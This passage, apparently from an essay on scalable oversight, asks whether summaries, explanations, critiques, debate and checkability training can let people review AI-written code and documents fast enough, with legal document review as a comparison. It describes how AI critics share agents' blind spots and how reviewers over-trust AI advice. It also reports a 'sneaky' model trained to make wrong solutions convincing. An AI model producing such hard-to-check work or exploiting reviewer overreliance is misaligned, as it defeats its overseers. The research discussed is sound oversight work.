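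Richard Feynman drew a picture for each way particles could interact and translated each line and junction into part of the formula. There are nine ways for two electrons to exchange two photons, so a physicist could draw nine pictures and work through them one at a time. Julian Schwinger had solved the same problem with algebra alone. Freeman Dyson proved that the two methods were mathematically equivalent, yet Feynman could solve complex problems far more quickly than people who used Schwinger's method, according to the American Physical Society. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the methods contained the same information but required different amounts of work.

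Feynman's diagrams were hard to learn at first, even for leading physicists. When he presented them to 27 colleagues in 1948, no one seemed able to follow him. Two years later, a graduate student and two other young physicists were exchanging letters to find out why they kept getting different answers to the same calculation. Dyson published step-by-step rules, but personal teaching seems to have mattered more. Between 1949 and 1954, more than four-fifths of the articles that used the diagrams in the main American physics journal came from researchers Dyson had worked with at Princeton, or from people those researchers had taught.

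Two of those researchers, Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, used the diagrams to calculate the strength of the electron's magnetism. They got 1.001147, which agreed very well with the measurements of the time but was wrong. Nobody corrected it for seven years, until Charles Sommerfield and André Petermann separately redid the calculation in 1957 and got about 1.001160. The diagrams had made it possible to attempt a calculation that people had hardly imagined before, but checking the result still meant doing the work again.

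A better notation helps authors as well as reviewers. If it lets people review twice as fast but also lets authors produce twice as much, the backlog still grows. Kaiser (2020) notes in *Teaching Feynman's Tools* that computers can now draw and evaluate thousands of Feynman diagrams in minutes.

These cases count against premise 3, that the pace of understanding depends mainly on the person. Feynman's colleagues were no cleverer in 1954 than in 1948, but those who had learned the diagrams could do far more. The cases are weaker evidence against premise 4, that no tool raises the pace enough, because each notation helped only after years of teaching, and on problems that physicists or merchants met repeatedly. The engineer, by contrast, has one morning to understand a pull request about refunds, and tomorrow's may concern something else.

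### What experiments have found

Historians can't tell how much of each gain came from the notation, because better teaching and new theory arrived at the same time. Experiments can separate these causes, and they usually show a smaller effect from notation.

In 1984, the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill tested which kinds of graph people read most accurately. They showed people pairs of marks and asked what percentage the smaller was of the larger. People were most accurate when they compared positions along a common scale, as in a simple bar chart. They were less accurate with lengths that started at different heights, and their errors with angles, as in a pie chart, were about twice as large as with positions. The result is solid for reading numbers off a graph, but it doesn't show how well people understand what those numbers mean.

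Code editors usually display keywords, names and comments in different colours. In 2015, Advait Sarkar asked ten programmers to work out the results of short programs and found that colour made them faster, though it helped experienced programmers less. In 2018, Christoph Hannebauer and colleagues gave similar comprehension tasks to 390 students in an introductory course and found no evidence that colour helped them answer correctly. Both results can be right, because Sarkar's concerns speed and Hannebauer's concerns accuracy. But nearly all programmers already use coloured text, so there is little left to gain from it.

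More ambitious displays have had mixed results. CodeCity draws a large program as a city, in which each building represents a part of the program and taller buildings have more functions. In a 2011 experiment by Richard Wettel and colleagues, people who used it gave 24% more correct answers and took 12% less time than people who used an ordinary code editor and a spreadsheet. Many of the questions were about the structure of the whole program, which the city shows, so it would help much less with the voucher question.

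The order of the files may also affect what reviewers notice. Enrico Fregnan and colleagues (2022) hid two faults in a code change and asked 106 people to review it. Half the participants saw one faulty file first and the other last, and the rest saw them the other way round. The odds of finding one of the faults were 64% lower when its file came last, but the order made no difference for the other fault. Many review tools list files alphabetically, so the engineer would lose nothing by moving the files that handle money to the top.

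### When a picture is harder to read

Visual programming languages let people write programs by connecting boxes with lines, and their inventors expected this to be easier than writing text. *Diagrams about Thoughts about Thoughts about Diagrams* lists some of their reasons, including the claim that a programmer could work with concrete images instead of abstract symbols.

In the early 1990s, Thomas Green and Marian Petre compared how quickly people understood text and diagrams in LabVIEW, a visual programming language for engineers. They asked experienced programmers questions about small programs containing several conditions. The programmers took longer to answer from the diagrams than from the text, including those who used LabVIEW in their work. A diagram places related things next to each other only if it is laid out well, and lines that cross the page can be as hard to follow as references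 between files.

In a 1995 article, Petre argued that reading a diagram is a skill. Experts drawing a diagram group related parts, line up similar ones and separate unrelated ones, even though the notation doesn't require it. Other experts use these hints to decide where to look. Novices often don't know which features matter, so they may miss a meaningful grouping or see a meaning in two boxes that are close together by accident.

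Larkin and Simon think physics students who refuse to draw diagrams may be behaving sensibly, because a student who hasn't learned to draw conclusions from a diagram will find it largely useless. Even a small change of notation can make years of practice much less useful. Someone who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic will struggle to read the same words in Roman letters. Chess masters have the same problem with a random board, where few of the patterns they have learned apply.

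In *External Cognition*, Scaife and Rogers quote researchers who complained in 1992 that many studies had found pictures useful for understanding text but nobody had a clear idea why. It is hard to predict whether a new display will help reviewers without knowing why pictures help when they do, so a company that buys one should test it on code with known faults.

### Larger hopes

Some computer scientists have hoped for much larger gains. In 1962, the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed a research programme to improve people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. He thought tools, language, methods and training should develop together. To show how much people depend on their tools, he tied a pencil to a brick and timed how much longer writing took. His group went on to invent the computer mouse and demonstrate early forms of linked documents and shared editing.

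Kenneth Iverson's programming language, APL, replaces whole loops with single symbols. For example, the expression +/⍳100 adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. In his 1979 Turing Award lecture, Iverson argued that such a notation lets people set details aside and notice general patterns. Someone who knows the symbols may be able to review one line of APL instead of ten lines of another language, but that line is unreadable to everyone else. APL has kept a devoted following but never became a common language for large software projects.

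The designer Bret Victor argued in 2012 that programmers shouldn't have to imagine what a computer is doing. In his demonstrations, he changed a number in a program and the picture or game it produced changed immediately. In 2017, Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen proposed using AI to create new tools of this kind. In one of their examples, a typeface designer moves a slider to make every letter bolder, and the AI system works out how each letter should change. They hoped that people would learn such operations well enough to think with them, as people do with numerals.

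Engelbart's inventions are now in almost every office, and nearly all engineers who review code use a mouse and links between files. But wide adoption does not show that these tools made understanding faster. The Microsoft programmers whom Bacchelli and Bird studied had all of them and still found understanding the change the key part of a review. Victor's demonstrations and Carter and Nielsen's essay show what is possible, but they include no comparison with people who used ordinary tools.

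Kasra Ferdowsi and colleagues tested an idea close to Victor's on AI-written code in 2024. They built an editor that showed a program's values as it ran, next to the lines that produced them, and compared people who had this display with people who had to run the code themselves. Those with the display were better at judging whether the AI system's suggestions were right, and found some tasks less mentally demanding. The study had only 17 participants and used short programs. The result is encouraging because people with the display no longer had to choose between running the code and trusting it.

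### A table of refunds

The engineer could use a similar display for the refund code. An ordinary program could run the new code on a set of £100 orders where the customer returns a £50 item, and put the results in a table.

| Payment | Voucher | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| £100 by card | None | £50 to the card |
| £100 by voucher | Valid | £50 to the voucher |
| £100 by voucher | Expired | £50 to the expired voucher |
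| £60 by card, £40 by voucher | Valid | £30 to the card, £20 to the voucher |
| £60 by card, £40 by voucher | Expired | £30 to the card, £20 to the expired voucher |

She can see in a few seconds that the third and fifth rows of the table are wrong. To find the same fault in the code, she would have to connect the rule for splitting refunds with a rule about vouchers in another file. The table also doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work, and she needs no training to read it.

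Such tables could save a lot of time, but no more than reviewers now spend on understanding. In Fagan's figures, preparation takes half of an inspector's time, so a display that made it instant and changed nothing else would double the speed of review. The engineer needs to go five times as fast to keep up with an agent that runs every night. By Amdahl's law, even a display that made understanding instant would achieve that only if understanding took up at least 80% of her review. She would do better to let the table replace some of the reading, which means accepting that nobody will understand the lines she skips.

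The table shows only where the money goes. It leaves out what happens if a customer returns two items at the same moment, how the code rounds a refund that doesn't divide evenly, and whether another engineer will be able to change the code next year. Someone also had to think of including expired vouchers, because every row would have looked right if the program had tried only valid ones.

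## Summaries, explanations and critiques written by AI

The engineer could ask a second AI system to read the agent's 3,000 lines, instead of choosing cases for a table of refunds herself. It could write a summary that shortens what she reads, an explanation that adds reasons, or a critique that points to suspected faults.

If she gets a summary, she still has to check that its statements are true and that it leaves out nothing important. She can compare a few sentences with the code, but to find omissions she has to read the code itself, which she hoped to avoid. If the second system also treats vouchers as if they never expire, expiry won't appear in its summary.

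An AI might explain that an agent's code splits refunds in proportion to payment because the shop's terms require it. The reviewer still has to check that the terms require this and that the code does it, because an AI that shares the agent's mistake can give a plausible reason for it.

A critique is usually easier to check than a summary or an explanation because it makes a specific claim. If it says that a particular line of code pays refunds on expired vouchers, a reviewer can test that line. But the reviewer can't learn from a critique about faults it doesn't mention. If the AI critic misses the same faults as the agent that wrote the code, it will raise no objection, and the reviewer may wrongly conclude that the code is sound.

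### Shorter texts and missing points

OpenAI researchers have used summaries to help people judge work that was too long to read. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarize whole novels. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarized the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People wrote or compared summaries at individual steps, so they never had to read the whole book. Without these steps, each human judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much.

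A reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can trace it through the earlier summaries to the original passage, but she can't trace a point that was left out. The summaries often omitted important details, and only about 5% matched the quality of human ones. Omissions also add up. If each round keeps 95% of the important points, three rounds keep 0.95³, or about 86%.

Summaries can also overstate findings. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they were based on. Three of the models turned limited findings into general ones in 26–73% of cases. The odds of overgeneralization were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in human ones, and asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made overgeneralization more likely. Newer models have replaced all ten, so the rates may have changed. A reviewer could easily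 overlook this kind of error. If the agent tested refunds only on card payments, the summary "refund tests pass" would be true but would mislead her.

### When an explanation helps

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews as positive or negative and answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. People with this advice did better than either people or the AI system alone. Explaining the advice brought no further improvement, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

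Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that an explanation improves decisions only if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify, and that most explanations don't. If a system highlights the words that led it to classify a review as positive, the reader still has to read the review to know whether the classification is right. A route drawn on a maze does make the answer easier to verify. Finding the way out can take minutes, but anyone can follow the route in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall.

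Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI. Participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when its explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze, and when correct answers paid more. This suggests that people often accept bad advice because checking it isn't worth the effort, so a company can reduce the problem by making advice easier to check.

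The thesis concerns single decisions, but code review has other purposes. An explanation of why the agent rounds before splitting a refund may help the engineer change that code next year, even if it doesn't help her decide whether to approve it today. But if the explanation is wrong, she will base that change on a mistake.

### Critiques and the people who use them

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), also at OpenAI, asked people to list the flaws in short summaries. Those who also saw up to eight critiques written by a model found about 50% more flaws and took little more time. To check that people weren't just accepting bad critiques, the researchers included summaries deliberately written to hide a flaw. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. About the same share of their criticisms were valid,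 71% with help and 73% without.

The model could detect some flaws that its critiques did not mention. When the researchers had it score summaries, it sometimes gave low scores to ones whose flaws its critiques left out. They found no clear sign that larger models closed this gap.

Two years later, OpenAI tried critiques on code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained partly on bugs that contractors had inserted into code written by ChatGPT. It caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

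CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People who started from its critiques caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports. In this experiment, human reviewers were therefore most useful for rejecting bad criticisms.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem and a person reviewed the critique, that person found a substantial problem in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when second reviewers checked "flawless" answers without a critique. Part of the difference arises because the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The programs in the main tests were also short, and the researchers did not study faults spread across many lines, such as the voucher fault.

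A critique has to save more time than people spend checking its false alarms. Suppose a critic makes 40 comments on the refund code, six of which identify serious faults, and the engineer needs three minutes to check each comment. She finds the six faults in two hours, whereas a careful reading that also caught six would take her ten. But she learns much less about the rest of the code by checking comments than by reading it. Critiques are therefore good evidence against premise 4, that no tool raises the pace of understanding enough, only if overseeing the code means finding its faults rather than understanding it.

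### What recent critics find and miss

Newer models find more errors, but different models miss different ones. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. The study didn't measure false alarms, so it doesn't show how much work it would take a person to use the combined list.

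*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, warns that planted errors can differ from natural ones and that AI checkers tend to confuse important mathematical errors with harmless typos. It adds that language models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper they write can read well but contain a fundamental problem that takes an expert a long time to find.

A study for MathArena, a project that tests AI on mathematics, avoided this problem by looking for real errors. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, describes it in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). They had the model GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from 793 preprints and search for counterexamples, specific cases in which a theorem is false. After a check of each counterexample, the papers fell into four groups:

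| Result | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| The wording fails, but the intended claim is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Gehrunger thinks the most likely reason for the fall in errors is that authors had begun to check their papers with AI before posting them. He also suggests that a model may have more trouble finding errors in arguments that AI helped to write. If so, some of the apparent improvement would come from the model missing the same errors as the AI that helped with the writing. The last figure in the table represents only two papers, so the fall in minor errors is stronger evidence than the fall in major ones.

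Counterexamples are the kind of explanation Fok and Weld recommend, because they are usually much easier to check than to find. But searching for them can detect only false theorems. A true theorem with a broken proof has no counterexample, so the study provides little evidence about how many of the proofs are correct.

AI can also catch mistakes that human reviewers have missed. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorem statements that people had translated into Lean and reviewed. Later AI audits found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the audits found that the original paper had left out an assumption and the theorem was false without it.

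More reviews don't help much if they all miss the same fault. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro drafted and then repaired after a checking tool called OSVerify found a major error. Three further reviews by OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. OSVerify may have succeeded because it worked differently rather than because it used another company's model, since it ran on an OpenAI model in another case in the paper.

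*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that AI reviewers both accept faulty code and reject correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make them more critical of correct code. A reviewer's explanation can be persuasive without reflecting the real basis for its decision, so an engineer would do better to test its claim than to judge the argument for it.

### A million pull requests

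*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects between May 2022 and February 2026. It compares each project's reviews from before the project used generative AI with those from two later periods. The first began when a language model started commenting on changes, and the second with the arrival of AI agents, which can also look through the project and run tools.

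The researchers divided the projects into three groups by how they had adopted AI reviewers. They measured the days from opening a pull request to deciding on it, per 1,000 changed lines. They also counted pull requests with at least one of six warning signs, such as a change of more than 500 lines or a missing description. The table compares the first period with the last.

| How projects adopted AI review | Share of pull requests with AI agent review in the last period | Days per 1,000 lines | Pull requests with a warning sign |
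|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 36% | 8.5 → 6.0 | 83.8% → 85.8% |
| Quickly, with language models | 93% | 5.4 → 5.3 | 83.6% → 88.0% |
| Quickly, once agents arrived | 76% | 10.4 → 5.9 | 81.0% → 83.5% |

Decisions became significantly faster in the first and third groups, and warning signs became significantly more common in the second. No group had both faster decisions and fewer warning signs.

The increase in warning signs doesn't show that the code got worse, because Zhong and colleagues did not count defects. The increase came mainly from one sign, which is that the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI tool that comments on every pull request will trigger this sign automatically. Relying on a single tool may still be a problem, because it can miss the same kinds of fault every time, but the sign is weak evidence of poor review. The study also measures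 elapsed time, including waiting, and cannot show that AI reviewers caused the difference.

In 75–95% of the pull requests where agents commented first or several agents took part in the review, an agent posted a summary of the change and a person answered with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. A reviewer who writes this may have read the code carefully or read only the summary.

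AI-written code often gets no recorded human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found that 61% had no recorded review. Of those with a review, 59% had only AI reviewers, 10% had only human ones and 31% had both, so about 16% of all the pull requests had a recorded human review. Some owners may have read their own agent's work without leaving a record.

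The gap in human review between AI-written and human-written code is smaller within projects that have both. Duma and colleagues found that people took part in reviewing 30% of AI-written pull requests in these projects and 31% of human-written ones. But 26% of the human comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix an error, compared with 2% on human-written code. Counting human comments can therefore make oversight look stronger than it is.

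### Debate before a human judge

A critique gives the reviewer one side of the case. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. They hoped each debater would expose the other's errors, so the judge could reach the right answer even if they couldn't work it out alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a full-length debate takes about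 two and a half minutes to read.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% when two AI advisers argued for opposing answers. It did not change significantly when a single adviser argued for one answer (51.3% to 48.8%). This supports using two opposing advisers instead of one, but guessing between two choices would be right half the time. The researchers had also arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic, which left more room for improvement. Weighted voting by groups of judges reached 65.3% accuracy.

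Weaker AI judges did not benefit reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. That fall could be due to chance. A company therefore can't assume that replacing the human judge with a cheaper model would keep the benefit.

Earlier results were also mixed. Carro and colleagues report that debate has helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but has not consistently beaten a judge working alone when everyone had the same information. The engineer's situation is closer to the second case, because she can open any file the debaters cite.

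Debate may work best when it leads to a small question that the judge can settle. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes having AI systems cooperate to reduce a dispute to such questions. For example, two systems that disagree about whether the refund code is safe might narrow the dispute to whether a refund can reach an expired voucher, which the engineer can check by running one order. But a stronger system may be able to hide the decisive question. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four oversight methods. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the system under oversight became stronger.

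### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but were still correct only 46% of the time, compared with 82% when the suggestion was right.

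One way to reduce overreliance on AI is to make people think before they see its suggestion. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice first, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses tools by user satisfaction may reject them.

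Deciding first can also make people ignore good advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found in 2022 that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI system's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong.

The remedy also takes time. If the engineer has to form her own opinion of all 3,000 lines before she sees a critique, she needs the full ten hours and the critique saves her no time. She could instead find the 20 places where the code moves money and write down what should happen in each. At two minutes each, that takes 40 minutes. She would then have an independent view of the most dangerous code but would depend on the critic for the rest.

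### Training models to write checkable work

Training a model on human approval can raise the rate of false approvals, because the model may learn to produce work whose faults people don't notice. Researchers have therefore tried rewarding models for work that is easy to check.

In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to solve school-level mathematics problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. The researchers then trained a smaller model, the verifier, to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. They rewarded the larger model for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be correct when the model was in a "helpful" role and incorrect when it was in a "sneaky" role. They then trained the verifier on both kinds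 of solution and repeated the process.

Over several rounds, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. The process that makes honest work clearer can therefore also make mistakes more convincing. The helpful model gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained solely for correct answers.

Whether checkability justifies the lower accuracy depends on how many wrong answers get past the reviewers. Suppose training for correct answers alone raises a model from 60% to 80% correct, and training for checkability raises it to 70%. Out of 100 solutions, the first model gets 20 wrong and the second 30. If reviewers miss half of the first model's errors, ten get through. The second model lets fewer through only if reviewers miss less than a third of its errors. The experiment used problems with known answers, and it is unclear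 how well the method would work for a 3,000-line program, where nobody has a complete list of the faults.

### One hour or ten

Suppose a summary lets the engineer review the refund code in one hour instead of ten, but omits 5% of the serious faults. Let s be the share of the faults covered by the summary that she recognizes, and f the share she would catch by reading all the code. The summary finds more faults when

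0.95 × s > f.

If she catches 60% either way, full reading finds slightly more, because the summary gives her only 57%. But if the code has to go live tomorrow, she must read for ten hours in one day, and she can manage only two careful hours. If she catches 60% of the faults in the code she reads during those two hours and 45% in the other eight, her average is

(2 × 60% + 8 × 45%) / 10 = 48%.

Using the summary, she would then find more faults in a tenth of the time. She would still find very slightly more even if her rate in the last eight hours fell only to 56%.

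This depends on her recognizing a fault as easily in a summary as in the code. The summary might correctly report that refunds go back to each payment method, but to notice the fault she would still have to remember that vouchers expire. If she recognizes only half of the faults the summary covers, she catches 47.5% of all faults, about the same as when she reads the code tired. If she recognizes 40%, she catches 38%, and she has to decide whether saving nine hours is worth the extra misses.

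A reviewer may catch more faults by reading summaries than by reading code in full if a coding agent runs every night. Suppose the agent opens five pull requests a week, each with ten serious faults, and the reviewer has ten hours for careful reading. She can read one pull request in full and catch six of the 50 faults. Or she can read summaries of all five in five hours and, if she recognizes half of the faults they cover, catch about 24. She would then have five hours left for the riskiest code. This comparison assumes that if she read one pull request in full, the company would merge the other four unread. If those four waited for her review, their faults would harm nobody in the meantime.

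The 5% figure also needs checking. If a colleague plants 20 faults and the summary omits one, the true omission rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. The omissions also may not be random. A summarizer that wrongly treats vouchers as never expiring will omit the expired-voucher fault every night, however carefully the engineer reads its summaries.

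## Letting a machine read the documents: legal discovery

An engineer who reads a summary of the agent's code is still trying to learn something about all of it. Lawyers have gone further, because for more than a decade courts have let them set aside huge numbers of documents that no person has read, as long as they can show that the search was reasonable.

Discovery, which English courts call disclosure, is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side gives the other the documents that bear on the case. If one side requests everything about the shredding of records, for example, the other side's lawyers have to find those documents and hold back any that are privileged, such as a client's confidential letters to its lawyers. Under American rules, an incomplete answer counts as a failure to answer, but judges must limit requests that cost more than they are worth. The lawyer in charge certifies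 the answer after "a reasonable inquiry".

Lawyers could read every page when a company's records filled a few cabinets. Email made that impractical. When Verizon merged with MCI, more than 200 lawyers reviewed about two million documents to answer a request from the Department of Justice. A 2012 study by the research organization RAND found that review made up 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents.

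All that reading did not give a dependable answer. Two teams later re-read 5,000 of the Verizon documents. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, calculated that the teams agreed on only 28% of the documents that at least one of them marked relevant.

### What keyword searches missed

The obvious shortcut is a keyword search. Lawyers judge a search by its recall, the share of relevant documents it finds, and its precision, the share of the documents it finds that are relevant. Recall is much harder to measure because nobody knows how many relevant documents the search missed.

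Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured both in a real lawsuit with about 40,000 documents, or 350,000 pages. Two defence lawyers made 51 requests, and two paralegals who knew the case searched for the documents. The paralegals revised each search until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then took random samples from the parts of the collection where they expected to find missed documents, and gave them to the lawyers without saying where the samples came from.

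Average precision was 79%, but average recall was only 20%. Even the 20% was an upper limit, because the samples did not cover the whole collection. The lawyers had seen only the documents the searches found, most of which were relevant, so they had little reason to suspect a problem.

The searches failed because people used many different words for the same thing. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but the people involved often called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began, "We all know why we're here". In another search, the researchers found that a device the lawyers knew as "trap correction" was also called the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". They spent more than 40 hours searching for such terms and stopped only because they ran out of time.

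Adding words to a query makes it more manageable but lowers recall. Suppose a searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each useful word, and each word has a 70% chance of appearing in a relevant document. If these chances are independent, a query that requires five such words will find

0.7¹⁰ = 2.8%

of the relevant documents. The lawyers could recognize a relevant document very consistently when they saw it. They couldn't predict how somebody else would have written it.

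### Reading two documents in a hundred

Technology-assisted review uses that ability to recognize documents. People judge some of the documents, and software classifies or ranks the rest based on their judgements.

Grossman and Cormack compared this method with human review using results from a 2009 research exercise. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron for documents on topics such as shredding and fantasy football. The University of Waterloo's team handled four topics with software originally developed to filter spam, and a company called H5 handled one. The reviewers they were compared with were law students and professional document reviewers, who had read samples of about 7,000 documents a topic. Senior lawyers settled disputed judgements. These are the averages for the five topics:

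| | Human review | Technology-assisted review |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 59.3% | 76.7% |
| Precision | 31.7% | 84.7% |
| Share of the collection people read | All of it, estimated from samples | 1.9% |

Only the difference in precision was statistically significant, not the difference in recall. On the football topic, the two methods were about equally good. The Waterloo team spent only about 118 hours on its four topics because it read little and read quickly. In the main stage, its members judged a document every three seconds.

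Many of the reviewers' mistakes were plain oversights. One professional marked an email that said "I'll be shredding 'till 11am" as having nothing to do with shredding. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that reviewers had missed on two topics and judged only 4% of them debatable. In *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, they conclude that reviewers disagree largely because of human error rather than differences of opinion.

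The comparison has serious weaknesses. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the 11 teams because they expected them to do well, and Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry. Across all 24 sets of results from the 11 teams, average recall was 41.4% and average precision was 51.3%. Human reviewers had better recall than this average, although it covers two additional topics. The teams could also appeal against the reviewers' judgements. The reviewers had no chance to reply, and the teams won about 90% of their appeals.

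Extrapolation from the samples also made the human results look worse. The organizers had sampled lightly from documents that no team selected, so a mistake on one of those could count up to 150 times as much as a mistake on another document. William Webber, an information scientist, found that the law students' precision on one topic was 41% within the sample and 5% after extrapolation.

Someone on the Waterloo team read every document it submitted, so the study did not pit software alone against people. It is good evidence that people using software well can match or beat a mediocre reading of every document, with far less work. It doesn't show that software beats careful lawyers, or that every product will do as well as the two best teams.

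Researchers later disputed how much human review adds after software has selected the documents. *Humans Against the Machines* (Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues) argued that attorney review greatly improves the result, reporting that it raised precision from 80.7% to 96.4% and lowered recall by less than three percentage points. *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) recalculated the figures and got a precision of 89.3%, with recall falling from 75% to 71.7%. Keeling and colleagues deny that they made an error. In both sets of figures, reviewers removed many irrelevant documents but also some relevant ones, so a human check at the end may not catch what the software missed.

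### How the review works

A senior lawyer first decides what counts as relevant. In older systems, reviewers then label a training set, the software learns which words and combinations of words distinguish relevant documents, and it applies what it has learned to the whole collection.

Continuous active learning has no separate training stage. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a version in which the user starts with a short query, a description of the topic or a single relevant document. The software ranks the collection and shows the reviewer the documents most likely to be relevant. It learns from each judgement and ranks the rest again, until people have reviewed nearly all the relevant documents.

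In the lawsuit Blair and Maron studied, a reviewer might have marked as relevant a memo about trap correction that also mentioned its inventor, Coxwell. The software could then have moved other documents containing his name up the list, and one of those might have mentioned the Roman circle method. It could have found many of these linked documents without anyone having to guess the next search term.

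Reviewers can't tell from the ranking alone when to stop. If few of the latest documents are relevant, they may have found most of the relevant ones, or the software may not yet have reached a group of relevant documents written in different words.

Another stopping rule uses hidden test documents. Before the review starts, a lawyer reads documents at random until she has found ten relevant ones, and keeps them secret from the people running the review. The review continues until it has found all ten. The chance that it stops before finding 70% of the relevant documents is at most 0.7¹⁰, which is again 2.8%.

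When the review stops, the lawyers read a random sample of the documents they had set aside unread and count how many are relevant. This is called an elusion test because it estimates what share of the unread documents are relevant ones that eluded the search.

### A million documents

A reviewer who reads 50 documents an hour would need 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, to read a million documents. Suppose instead that a team uses continuous active learning, reads 150,000 documents in 3,000 hours and finds 60,000 relevant ones. It sets aside the other 850,000, then spends 48 hours reading a random sample of 2,400 of them and finds 12 relevant.

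That is 0.5% of the sample, so the team estimates that it missed 0.5% of 850,000, or 4,250 documents. Its estimated recall is

60,000 / (60,000 + 4,250) = 93%.

The sample may, by chance, have contained an unusually high or low share of relevant documents. With 12 relevant documents in 2,400, the 95% range for the number missed is about 2,200 to 7,400, so recall is probably between 89% and 96%. If the team doubled the sample and found 24, the range for recall would narrow only slightly, to between 90% and 96%.

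Recall can be poor even when the elusion rate is low. If the team had found only 4,000 relevant documents, the same 0.5% rate would mean it had missed more than half of the total.

The test also covers only the documents that nobody read. Suppose the reviewers correctly recognized 80% of the relevant documents they looked at, which would be as good as the best result among the human reviewers in the Enron exercise. The 60,000 they found would then be 80% of 75,000, and they would have rejected another 15,000 by mistake. Recall would be

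60,000 / (75,000 + 4,250) = 76%.

Most of the missed documents would be ones a person had read. To measure its recall, a team therefore has to sample the documents its reviewers rejected as well as those it set aside unread. It should also mix the sample with other documents, because people who expect to find almost nothing tend to miss more of what is there.

### What courts have asked for

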